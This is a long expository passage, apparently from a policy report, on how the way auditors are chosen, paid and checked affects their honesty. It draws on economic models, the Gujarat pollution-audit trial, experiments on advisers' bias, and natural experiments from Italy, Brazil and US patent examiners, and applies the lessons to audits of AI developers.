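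Severe penalties for the company can make collusion worse. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models shareholders who use auditors' reports to decide how to treat a manager who knows more than they do. The audits are useful only if the auditors have good information and the manager has a lot to lose. But a larger punishment also makes the manager willing to pay a larger bribe, so preventing collusion costs more. The paper concludes that shareholders should not aim for the greatest possible deterrence, even if audits are free. A law that raised fines on AI developers for failed audits without raising auditors' penalties would have the same side effect.

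Kofman and Lawarree also compare internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who cost money but never collude. The best contract may call for external audits at random. However, the model assumes that external auditors are honest, and having a separate office does not guarantee this. An outside firm that a developer picks and pays resembles the model's internal auditor because it may also collude.

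### Dividing what auditors know

Splitting the work between overseers can reduce the payment each can demand for staying silent. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, modelled self-interested regulators with separate tasks and ways of monitoring a firm, and found that competition between them can make collusion cheaper to prevent.

In an invented example, a developer has two hidden faults. It loses $1 million if one comes out, because regulators then hold back the model, and $1.2 million if both do. A single auditor who finds both could charge up to $1.2 million to hide them. If two auditors instead find one fault each, neither knows what the other has found. If one reports, hiding the remaining fault saves the developer only $0.2 million, so an auditor who wants to be sure that the developer will accept can ask for no more than that. The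 two can then charge at most $0.4 million between them, and a government could keep both honest with much smaller rewards than a single auditor would require.

Laffont and Martimort write that this result holds when regulators make offers that the firm will accept whatever its characteristics. An auditor willing to risk a refusal could ask for $1 million, and two auditors who share information could bargain as a single auditor. Such coordination is a real concern in AI, where a small group of people does most of the auditing. In *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, Martimort (1999) found that a firm earns less from its private information when it faces two regulators instead of one, but that resources are also used less efficiently.

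### Bounties and false alarms

A government could try to offset the incentive to report mild findings by paying for harsh ones. With a bounty of $0.5 million per violation, an auditor who found nothing would gain by falsely reporting a violation unless *q* × *s* × *D* exceeded $0.5 million. At the same 16% risk of exposure, *D* must be more than about $3.1 million to deter this. Random assignment doesn't help, because the bounty doesn't come from the company.

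If the company still chooses the auditor, the two biases partly offset each other. An auditor who hides a real violation gains $0.8 million in future work but gives up the $0.5 million bounty, for a net gain of $0.3 million. The government could remove that gain by raising the bounty to $0.8 million. But it would need to know what each auditor expects to earn from the company, and a bounty set too high would encourage false alarms.

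*Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) studies this trade-off for enforcers who can take bribes from offenders and frame the innocent. Rewards for reporting violations reduce bribery but encourage framing, so the paper finds that the best reward may be fairly low or fairly high, depending on which problem is worse. False accusations hurt the innocent and also weaken the incentive to obey the law. If an offender expects to pay $1,000 and an innocent person expects to pay $200, obeying the law saves only $800. Similarly, a developer that expects to fail its audit either way has less reason to pay for good safeguards.

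An enforcer can also threaten a false accusation and take money to drop it. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the state should not punish this kind of extortion, because some enforcers would frame people instead, which is worse. They accept that other assumptions can change this conclusion. A bounty makes the problem worse in any case, because an auditor who gives up a $0.5 million bounty by staying silent will demand more from the company.

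Bounties can also discourage auditors from investing in good testing. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled a market in which AI companies must use private regulators. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good testing, and companies see that choice before deciding whether to be safe. In the main example, good testing costs 1 unit and catches 60% of unsafe companies, while poor testing catches none. A company may learn to behave safely only when its regulator tests well. That regulator then catches nobody, collects no bounty and loses the 1 unit it spent on testing, so regulators stop investing and companies become reckless again. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* similarly warns that enforcers paid per detection may avoid intense monitoring because strong deterrence reduces their income.

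Bova and colleagues propose paying every regulator and taking the money back if an unsafe company gets past it. With a payment of 1.2 units and companies that respond to good testing, a good regulator makes 0.2 and a poor one makes nothing. The scheme is much weaker if companies are reckless whatever the regulator does, because a good regulator then expects to keep only 0.43 of the payment, less than its testing cost.

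The proposal needs a government that can discover what the private regulators missed, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge. Their economic model also doesn't include false alarms. If a real auditor lost money for every violation it missed but not for reporting one that didn't exist, it could protect itself by failing almost every AI model.

### When a biased investigator is useful

Outcome-based rewards are less dangerous when the person who gets them does not decide the case. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) uses this idea to explain why an organisation might hire two people to argue opposite sides instead of one impartial investigator. The model assumes that finding evidence takes effort and that the organisation can base pay only on the final decision, not on the evidence.

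For an AI model, the choices might be full release, no release, or a limited release if the evidence is balanced or missing. A single investigator who has to look for evidence on both sides would have little reason to keep looking after finding that a safeguard fails, because evidence that it usually works could offset that finding and lead to a limited release. Paying for a limited release doesn't solve this, since the investigator could get one by finding nothing. If one person is rewarded when the model is released and another when it is held back, each has a reason to search.

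*Partisan Advocates* extends the model to people who already favour one side, and finds that they cost less to hire than impartial ones. The result still assumes a decision maker who can hear both sides. Each advocate will hide unhelpful evidence, so the opponent must be able to find it. In a dispute about an AI model, the developer has far more staff than its opponent and controls the records. A team paid well to find failures could balance this, but only if it had good access and a separate judge decided the dispute. Paying an auditor this way would be a serious fault if the auditor's report counted as the verdict.

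### Paying for accuracy

An accuracy-based reward depends on whether the auditor's finding matches an independent re-test. A government might offer a $1 million bonus for a match and re-test one audit in five, using a test that is right 80% of the time. An auditor who knows the truth and reports it expects to earn 0.2 × 0.8 × $1 million, or $160,000. One who misreports expects 0.2 × 0.2 × $1 million, or $40,000. The expected gain from honest reporting is therefore $120,000, whether the alternative is to hide a failure or invent one.

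But the bonus doesn't remove other temptations. The company in the first example is still offering $800,000 worth of future work for a mild finding, and the bonus would have to exceed about $6.7 million to outweigh that offer alone. It makes more sense to assign auditors at random first and then pay for accuracy.

The re-test must use the same version of the model and the same standard, or an honest auditor may lose money because the two teams tested different things. The auditor should not know in advance which findings will get a re-test. The second team should not depend on the developer or see the first verdict before reaching its own.

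Paying auditors to match a re-test works poorly when false claims are rare. If 95% of safety claims are true, an auditor who passes every claim without testing will match a perfect re-test 95% of the time. Even an auditor who runs a test may ignore a failed result. If the test is right 80% of the time, a claim that fails it still has only a 17% chance of being false, so an auditor paid only for matching would pass it.

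The auditor could instead report the 17% and lose money in proportion to the square of the difference between that probability and the result, which is 1 if the claim is false and 0 if it is true. Under this rule, the auditor minimizes its expected loss by reporting what it really believes. The payer could also secretly include models with known faults, which would make passing everything a bad strategy.

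Rewarding auditors for agreeing with each other is a poor substitute for rewarding them for agreeing with an independent re-test. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) describes a scheme in which auditors vote on whether a "skill", an add-on for a language model, is malicious, and the losing side forfeits part of its stake. In a simulation with 15 honest auditors and 5 malicious ones, the honest auditors' stakes grew from 100 to about 189 over 600 rounds. In the accompanying analysis, truthful voting is the only stable strategy, but this result assumes that the other 19 auditors vote truthfully and so reach the right answer. If most of them miss the same problem, an auditor who notices it and votes truthfully forfeits part of their stake.

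### Where the models fail

All these models assume that auditors know when they are misreporting. An auditor who misreports out of sincere trust in a developer doesn't weigh future contracts against the risk of exposure, so a larger penalty may have little effect. Removing the future contracts could still help if the prospect of them influences the auditor unconsciously. Experiments can test whether real auditors respond as the models predict. One such trial, in Gujarat, India, changed how factory auditors were chosen, paid and checked.

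Other safety claims cannot be scored, because nobody learns the truth in time. One auditor may say that a model has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and another may say 0.1%. Five years without a catastrophe would be 95% likely if the first auditor is right and 99.5% likely if the second is, so five safe years would be far too little evidence to decide who deserves a bonus.

A re-test can settle narrower questions, such as whether a model really broke into a simulated network, but it can't show that the simulation resembles a real network. Paying auditors for accuracy could give them a reason to choose claims that a re-test can settle and spend less time on the possibility of a catastrophe.

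## Experiments: how auditors report when pay and selection change

The economic models predict that auditors will report more honestly if the company stops choosing and paying them and someone independent repeats part of their work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this on factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The models leave out that people can favour a client without realising how much, which psychologists have studied in experiments.

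### Safeguards that Gujarat already had

Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting plants have had to file an environmental audit every year. The state's High Court introduced the scheme because government inspections were failing. Each plant hires and pays an audit firm, whose staff visit on three days spread over the year, measure pollutants in the smoke and waste water, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

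The scheme already had rules against biased auditing, as Duflo and colleagues describe. Each four-person team needed degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and had to renew its certificate every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. Three former heads of the American financial regulator had asked Congress to make listed companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not do so. If the regulator found an auditor's reports inaccurate, it could take away the auditor's certificate and void its reports on other plants.

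Before the trial, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. A plant could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and the average price was about 24,000. Textile plants were by far the most common kind in the trial, and a proper audit of one cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Many of the auditors with the best reputations said they had cut back or closed their audit business because they could not report accurately and still make a profit, according to Duflo and colleagues' report for the trial's funder.

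Under the old rules, a plant that had to change auditors after three years could pick another lenient one. The threat of losing a certificate works only if someone checks the reports, and the regulator thought the reports so useless that its review was mostly a formality.

### The trial

The trial covered all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that had to file this kind of audit. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the others kept the old one.

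In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

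Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at some plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems. The table shows how many readings of dust from boiler chimneys fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-check readings just below the limit |
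|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

An auditor inventing a reading would choose a number in this band because it passes without looking suspiciously clean. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, but back-checks found that 59% did. The back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Some clean plants were therefore reported as dirtier than they were, probably because inventing an ordinary pass was cheaper than measuring a very good one.

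Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

The new system seems to have changed how individual firms reported, rather than simply attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. Over the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard when the researchers assigned it to the plant than when the plant hired it. Firms that filed false readings were therefore evidently able to file accurate ones. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the back-check reading from the auditor's, points the same way but is less certain (*p* = 0.12).

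### Which of the four changes worked

The trial can't show which change made auditors more honest, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could keep a higher fee without doing more work, or pass some of it back to the plant. Back-checks alone would leave lenient auditors in demand, and random assignment alone wouldn't help if the fee didn't cover the measurements. This fits the incentive inequality, since the package both reduced the gain from softening a report and raised the risk of exposure. But a different combination might have worked as well for less money.

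Timing gives some evidence about the effect of accuracy pay. During the first year, auditors in the new system reported gradually less pollution, as expected if plants were getting cleaner. When accuracy pay began, the pollution they reported jumped by 0.257 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings usually vary) relative to the old system. The researchers conclude that the bonus made auditors report more of the pollution that was there.

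This is weaker evidence than the main result because accuracy pay was not randomly assigned. More audit firms joined the new system in the second year, so a change in the mix of firms could explain part of the jump. The bonus can't explain the whole improvement, since auditors in the new system were already reporting higher readings in the first year.

Duflo and colleagues also report what they call tentative evidence that back-checks work without the other reforms. When the colleges began to visit plants in the old system, audit firms that had recently been back-checked became more accurate at those plants, even though the plants still chose and paid them.

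### From honest reports to less pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system than in the old one. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of this difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers think those readings were genuine, because those plants had records of breaking the rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be chance.

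The dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The way the regulator applied penalties probably explains this. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than 50% got the harshest responses, such as a closure warning or disconnection from water and electricity, in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely.

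A second trial, run at the same time and partly on the same plants, supports this reading. Duflo and colleagues hired retired regulator staff to make extra inspections, which raised the average from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. The regulator cited these plants for more than twice as many violations, but did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties. In a preliminary analysis, pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no change.

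The new system also did not make plants submit to an audit, and better incentives for auditors can't improve reports that are never written. About 30% of plants filed no report in each year, often claiming that the rule did not apply to them, and many went unpunished. The researchers suspect that the plants that didn't file under the old system included especially dirty ones.

### Accountants who judge for a client

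Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their readings were false. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, studied cases where the right answer is a matter of judgment. They recruited 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States and gave them five accounting problems that the official rules did not clearly settle. Half the auditors read that the company in question had hired them, and the others read that they worked for an outsider who might invest in it.

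Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor. They also tended to value the company's finances more favourably, but not by a statistically significant amount. Years of experience made no difference to the results. The 8-point gap is modest, but no real client was involved and the auditors had good reason to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice.

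In the second experiment, 112 volunteers worked in groups of four, as the buyer and seller of an invented company and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers privately told the experimenter what they really thought the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of accounting and finance professors had settled on. The sellers' advisers averaged $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million, although they had read the same documents and their clients would never see these estimates.

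The advisers partly recognised their own bias, rating it 4.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 10. But the buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by only $0.13 million, when those estimates were $4.2 million below the panel's.

Some advisers earned a fixed fee, some earned a share of the client's result, and some could hope for future business from the client. These differences had no clear effect on the private estimates, and even advisers on a fixed fee favoured their client. A third experiment varied how well adviser and client knew each other. Some pairs never met, while others spent a few minutes talking about their home towns and hobbies. Advisers who never met their client favoured the client by $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for those who did meet, but the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.11). Each experiment had only 56 advisers spread over six conditions,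 so it could easily have missed a real effect of money or friendship.

These results seem to conflict with Gujarat, where paying for accuracy probably helped. But the stakes were much higher in Gujarat, where the most accurate auditors earned about $370 more per audit than the least accurate, while the advisers could earn only a few dollars. A Gujarat auditor could also earn the bonus by taking measurements and recording them. The advisers had nothing to measure, and they were offered money for accuracy only after they had spent the session considering the company from one side's point of view. Money can persuade people to report what they know, but it helps much less when they sincerely believe the wrong answer. For those judgments, whom the auditor works for from the start matters more.

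### Experts who thought one side had hired them

Daniel Murrie and colleagues studied the same problem in professionals who believed the work was real. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), they paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess offenders from identical files. They led some to believe the prosecution had hired them and others to believe the defence had. The experts scored each offender with two standard tools, the PCL-R, which measures psychopathy, and the Static-99R, which estimates the risk that a sex offender will reoffend.

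Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they worked for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, rather than 50%. On the PCL-R, prosecution experts' scores averaged about three points higher, and in nearly a third of all possible pairings the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. The researchers found the effect in only some experts.

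The bias was weaker on the Static-99R, which leaves less to the expert's judgment, according to a Palo Alto University guide to PCL-R training. AI auditors could likewise score a model's answers using questions that require less judgment. "Did the code get into the test network?" leaves less room for allegiance than "Was this answer useful to an attacker?"

Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge whether an allegation of child sexual abuse was credible. They told each participant that the defence, the victim's side or the court had hired them. The credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the allegation than those working for the victim's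 side did. A reader who compared only the final ratings would have missed this difference, so a second AI auditor has good reason to check the test logs as well as the conclusion.

Half of the participants also used a method from intelligence analysis, comparing each piece of evidence with every possible explanation in a grid. This did not significantly change the ratings or the choice of evidence. Otzipka and Volbert also describe earlier studies of the same kind of case. Sauerland and colleagues produced the bias with letters from the two sides, but asking people to consider both sides or alternative scenarios did not remove it. Arbiyah and colleagues tried similar letters and could not produce the bias. These studies mostly used people playing the part of an expert, which may explain some of the difference from Murrie's professionals. The evidence in each case may also explain some of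 it, since earlier research found more allegiance where the evidence was ambiguous.

Experts can also choose their side before anyone hires them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) reports a survey that asked 206 forensic psychologists whether they would take death penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for either side. None would work only for the prosecution, and 42 refused all such cases. Something similar could happen in AI if the people most worried about the technology refused to work inside developers. Random assignment of auditors would not correct this, because it can only draw from those willing to take part.

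### Whether disclosure cures a conflict of interest

The Gujarat results show how little the easiest response to a conflict of interest, disclosing it and letting readers make allowances, can achieve. The regulator knew that plants chose and paid their auditors, and the auditors still misreported.

The regulator could not correct the reports just by knowing about the auditors' conflict of interest. Under the old system, auditors classed about 85% of readings as compliant when the true figure was about 56%. A regulator that knew both figures could work out that about a third of the passes were false, but not which ones, so it could not decide which plants to penalise.

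Disclosure also relies on people to judge the size of their own bias, or on readers to guess it. In Moore and colleagues' second experiment, an adviser who honestly disclosed a bias of $0.13 million would have misled a reader more than an adviser who said only "I work for the buyer". Similarly, investors can find out who pays a credit rating agency, but they cannot work out from that what the rating should have been. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

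A warning could even make the advice worse, if advisers who have given one feel free to exaggerate or clients take it as proof of honesty. In a Carnegie Mellon University dissertation on disclosure's "many shortcomings", Cain suggested that the organisation where people work can ease or worsen such problems.

Disclosing conflicts is still useful when someone has the power to act on the information. An outsider needs to know who paid an auditor to decide whether to ask for a back-check, and a regulator can't bar conflicts it doesn't know about.

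### From factory chimneys to AI models

The Gujarat trial is good evidence that an auditor's report can depend on who chooses, pays and checks the auditor, even when the auditor's skills stay the same. It also shows that licences and rotation can fail when nobody checks the work. This dependence is not specific to factories, but the size of the improvement is much less likely to carry over to AI.

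One reason is the cost of checking. Back-checks in Gujarat cost about $180 per plant per year, because a technician could return with the same equipment and take another sample. Repeating a six-week examination of an AI developer's tests would cost far more. However, a developer can store the exact version of a model and the log of every request, whereas smoke disperses. A second team could then repeat the most important tests without starting again, if it had the developer's permission or a legal right to do so.

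Random assignment also needs enough auditors. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. If an official had to draw from four AI auditors and exclude any that had recently advised the developer or hired its staff, only one might be left. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as it certainly would with a frontier developer, but longer assignments also increase the risk of capture.

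Accuracy pay is also hard to apply without an agreed measure. Everyone in Gujarat accepted what a milligram of dust was, so a large gap between two readings taken days apart was a sign that something was wrong. AI auditors have no agreed unit for how much a model helps with a cyberattack, so accuracy pay would suit only narrower results, such as whether a model reached a protected file.

The effect on pollution may be the hardest part to reproduce in AI auditing. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants that later filed audits, so a polluting plant had reason to fear an honest report. If a developer can release its model whatever the auditor finds, more accurate audits may change very little.

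The small number of developers also makes the trial hard to repeat. Suppose researchers randomly assigned three of seven developers to a new audit system, which they could do in 35 ways. Even if all three then had more accurate audits than any of the other four, a result that extreme in either direction would happen by chance 2 times in 35, or about 6%.

An experiment like Murrie's would be easier, because it needs many evaluators but only one set of evidence. Researchers could give the same test logs to a hundred qualified evaluators, and tell half that the developer had hired them and half that an insurer had. Any difference between the two groups' conclusions would measure how much the client matters. The researchers could then repeat the experiment, requiring everyone to fix scoring rules in advance, and see whether the difference shrank.

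## Studies of official records: appointment, job security and later careers

The regulator in Gujarat let researchers change how factories got their auditors. Researchers can rarely change a judge's tenure or a civil servant's next job, so they search official records for cases in which a law or a lottery has already made a similar change.

### How a natural experiment works

Simply comparing overseers can mislead. If towns with lenient auditors have worse finances, the leniency may have caused the trouble, or troubled towns may have looked for lenient auditors. In a *natural experiment*, something unrelated to the towns, such as a lottery, a quota or an expiry date, determines which overseer each town gets, so towns with different overseers should be alike in other ways, much as in a randomised trial.

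When a new rule takes effect in different places at different times, researchers usually compare changes in places that have the rule with changes in places that don't yet have it, a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose one town gets a new kind of auditor in 2013, and its yearly surplus rises from €100 to €115 per resident. Another town keeps its old auditor until 2015, and its surplus rises from €100 to €107 over the same period. Researchers would attribute €8 of the first town's €15 rise to the new auditor, because the second town's €7 rise is the best available estimate of what would have happened anyway. That estimate is wrong if the first town was already improving faster for some other reason.

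### Italy's switch to a random draw

Since 1990, every Italian municipality has had to have outside accountants audit its budget. They also advise the town and send their findings to a national Court of Auditors, which can start proceedings against the town. The town council used to appoint them for three years and could reappoint them once. The mayor always has a majority on the council, so the mayor in effect chose the auditors. The council could dismiss an auditor during the term only by proving neglect or a breach of duty, so auditors had little reason to fear dismissal but could easily lose a second term.

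In August 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government replaced the mayor's choice of auditor with a random draw. A computer draws three names for each post from a public list, and the town must take the first person who is eligible and accepts. Each town switched when its current auditor's term ran out, between the end of 2012 and 2015. Those dates depended on old appointment cycles unrelated to the towns' finances, so Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could compare towns that switched early with towns that were still waiting. Her data cover 5,603 municipalities from 2007 to 2015.

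The draw broke most of the ties between auditors and mayors. Before it, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited, 57% got a second term and 7% had the same surname as a local politician. Afterwards all three figures were about 1% or lower.

Towns with an auditor drawn by lot raised their net surplus by 8% and their debt repayments by 9% without cutting spending. Their property tax revenue rose by more than 20%, mostly because they taxed previously untaxed property rather than raised rates. The effect was larger where more housing had gone undeclared. Vannutelli suggests that mayors had tolerated some tax evasion for political reasons and stopped when an independent auditor tightened their budgets.

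The Gujarat trial changed auditors' fees, their selection and the checks on their work all at once, so its results don't separate the effect of pay from the effects of the other changes. Italy's reform left the national minimum and maximum for auditors' pay unchanged, so higher pay can't explain the improvement there.

The draw still changed several things at once, including who became an auditor, which town they got and whether they could hope for a second term. Vannutelli found signs that each mattered. In towns of fewer than 5,000 people, most of the gain came where the draw picked someone new to municipal auditing, but larger towns, where the law required experience, also improved. The gains came mainly from auditors who lived at least an hour away. They were also bigger where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term, and so could still have been reappointed, than where the auditor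 had been in a second. The incentive model predicts this difference, but the evidence for it is more limited because Vannutelli could identify the last auditor before the reform in only about 40% of towns.

The main weakness is that nobody repeated the audits to check them, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the auditors' reports. The auditors also advised the towns, so a new auditor could have raised revenue by giving better advice on collecting taxes, without being any more honest than the last one. Towns still waiting for a draw also improved if they were near a town that had already had one, by about 60% of the main effect. Vannutelli interprets this as deterrence. If she is right, the reform had partly changed the waiting towns too, so comparing the other towns with them understates its effect.

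An auditor with no ties to a town may also know less about it. In the latest summary of the study, Vannutelli reports that the gains grew with the auditors' expertise and says there may be a trade-off between bias and information. Italy could exclude the mayors' friends because it had more than 150,000 registered accountants. Vannutelli notes that limits on how long an auditor can serve a client have been less effective in the United States, where a few firms dominate the market. Frontier AI is much more like the American case than the Italian one.

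The reform also had powerful opponents. In December 2019, during budget negotiations with the national government, Italy's large municipalities won back the right to choose the heads of their audit boards.

### Career officials and politicians in Brazil's audit courts

In Italy, the draw changed both who the auditors were and their incentives at the same time. The effect of who chose an overseer is easier to see in Brazil's state audit courts, because different people choose the members of the same court. *Can Politicians Police Themselves?* (Hidalgo, Canello and Lima-de-Oliveira, 2016) examined 22,542 decisions on municipal accounts in six states between 2000 and 2009.

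Each court has seven councillors. The state legislature picks four and the governor picks one, both with few restrictions. The governor must pick the other two from lists of three names, one of career auditors and one of public prosecutors. When a councillor is away or has retired, a career auditor temporarily fills the seat. These substitutes were hired through open competition, not chosen by politicians.

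Every year a lottery assigns each municipality's accounts to one councillor. The court's permanent staff examine the accounts first, so politicians and career officials on the court get evidence of the same quality. The councillor then recommends approval or rejection. In the four states with relevant records, the other councillors overruled fewer than 9% of these recommendations.

A municipality's accounts were rejected about 25% of the time. The table shows how much lower that chance was when the municipality drew one kind of councillor rather than another.

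| Councillor the municipality drew | Compared with | Fall in the chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Political appointee | Any career official | 2.3 percentage points |
| Career official the governor chose | Substitute | 3.4 points |
| Political appointee | Substitute | 4.6 points |
| Political appointee of the mayor's own party | Political appointee of another party | 4 points |
| Political appointee of the mayor's own party | Substitute | 9.3 points |

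The governor's choice made a difference even when it was limited to a list of three qualified people. Career officials whom a governor had chosen behaved almost exactly like political appointees, and the 0.2-point gap between them could easily be chance. The reason may be that governors picked the more lenient candidates, as Hidalgo and colleagues think. As substitutes, the officials who later won a permanent seat had rejected 37% of the accounts they judged, compared with 45% for those who never won one. They may also have been lenient because they wanted the seat, and with only eight officials who won one, it is hard to tell.

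The stricter officials may not have been right, because nobody went back to check which accounts deserved rejection. Career officials may have rejected accounts over trivial paperwork problems that a former politician sensibly ignored. Political appointees were also more lenient to mayors from the party that had appointed them, which is harder to excuse because a mayor's party has no bearing on whether the accounts are in order.

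The results about substitutes are less certain than the rest. They come from only three of the six states, and Hidalgo and colleagues had not planned the two comparisons between political appointees and substitutes in advance. In three states, cases sometimes moved to another councillor after the lottery, so the researchers used the original draw to correct for this.

The councillors may have been lenient because they sympathised with people whose careers resembled their own, much as the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment sincerely favoured their clients. Fear of dismissal can't explain the leniency, because the governor and legislature cannot remove a councillor. Hidalgo and colleagues found little sign of political calculation either. The gap between political appointees and career officials did not widen when a decision could come out in time for an election, and it disappeared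 in larger municipalities, whose mayors are the most useful allies.

Career officials were stricter than political appointees only on courts whose politicians came from varied parties. On those courts, political appointees were about 8 percentage points less likely to reject accounts, while on courts with less variety the two groups hardly differed. One explanation is that career officials fear reprisals from their colleagues when those colleagues are allies of each other. Members of an AI panel could face the same problem if most of them came from one developer or one research community, even if nobody outside the panel could retaliate against them.

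The Brazilian courts already assign investigation and judgment to different people, as the theory of separated functions recommends. Career staff carried out all the investigations, and the bias arose when others judged their evidence. An AI audit system would have the same fault if it protected its testers but let a minister or a developer choose the judging panel.

### Patent examiners and the firms that later hired them

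Overseers whom nobody can reappoint or dismiss may still be thinking about their next job. US patent examiners decide whether inventors get patents, and many later join the law firms that file patent applications. After two years, an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 a year, while a patent lawyer can start at up to $160,000.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched just over one million patent applications from 2001 to 2015 with the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Each application goes to a small group of specialists and is assigned almost at random within the group, so an examiner can't easily pick out a favourite firm's best applications. Supervisors have to review junior examiners' decisions, but they are busy and mostly approve them.

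In simplified form, Tabakovic and Wollmann estimated

*grant* = *β* × *hire* + *examiner* + *firm* + *year* + *error*

Here *grant* is 1 if the firm gets its patent and 0 if it gives up, and *hire* is 1 if that firm later hires that examiner. The next three terms control for the examiner's usual leniency, the usual quality of the firm's applications and how readily patents were granted that year, so *β* is the extra leniency an examiner shows a future employer.

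For example, an examiner might grant 60% of applications overall but 75% of those from a firm that later hires her. If other examiners also approve that firm's applications at a rate 6 percentage points above average, its better applications explain 6 of the 15 points, and *β* is the remaining 9. In the real data, *β* was between 8.5 and 11.9 percentage points, depending on how much the researchers controlled for. Examiners therefore granted about 13% to 18% more patents to the firms that later hired them.

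Patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21% to 27% fewer citations from other patents. Citations are a common measure of quality, so this counts against an innocent explanation in which examiners admire firms that do good work, approve more of their applications and then want to work there. If the firms had filed better applications, one would expect more citations.

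Examiners were also more lenient toward firms that never hired them but were in the same postal district as their future employer. Their grant rate for these firms was about 5 points higher, probably because they hoped to work in that area and did not know which firms would have a vacancy. Examiners who left for private practice also favored firms near the universities they had attended, while those who stayed at the patent office did not. The bias was stronger in years when firms hired many examiners, such as 2005, than in years such as 2009, when they hired about a third as many.

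These findings do not prove that examiners and firms struck a bargain. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding, or just a norm of being pleasant to possible employers, would leave the same pattern in the records. Which examiners left and where they went was also not random, so some unobserved sympathy between an examiner and a firm could explain part of the effect. But such sympathy would not easily explain why the effect was stronger when firms were hiring.

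### When a future employer rewards rigour

The patent office may not be typical of the *revolving door*, the movement of staff between an agency and the firms it oversees. Tabakovic and Wollmann report that studies of bank examiners have tended not to find capture. They also cite a 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, by deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal. It found that law firms that defend companies against the SEC hired its harsher prosecutors, which would give an ambitious SEC lawyer a reason to be tough. However, the result did not concern particular defendants, so a lawyer could have been tough in general and gentler with a future employer's clients.

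Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* reports that the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 789 notices in five years from former SEC staff who planned to represent outside companies before the agency. Some filed within days of leaving. But a count of moves doesn't show whether anyone had been lenient beforehand, and researchers disagree about whether the moves do harm. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that whether they do can depend on the agency.

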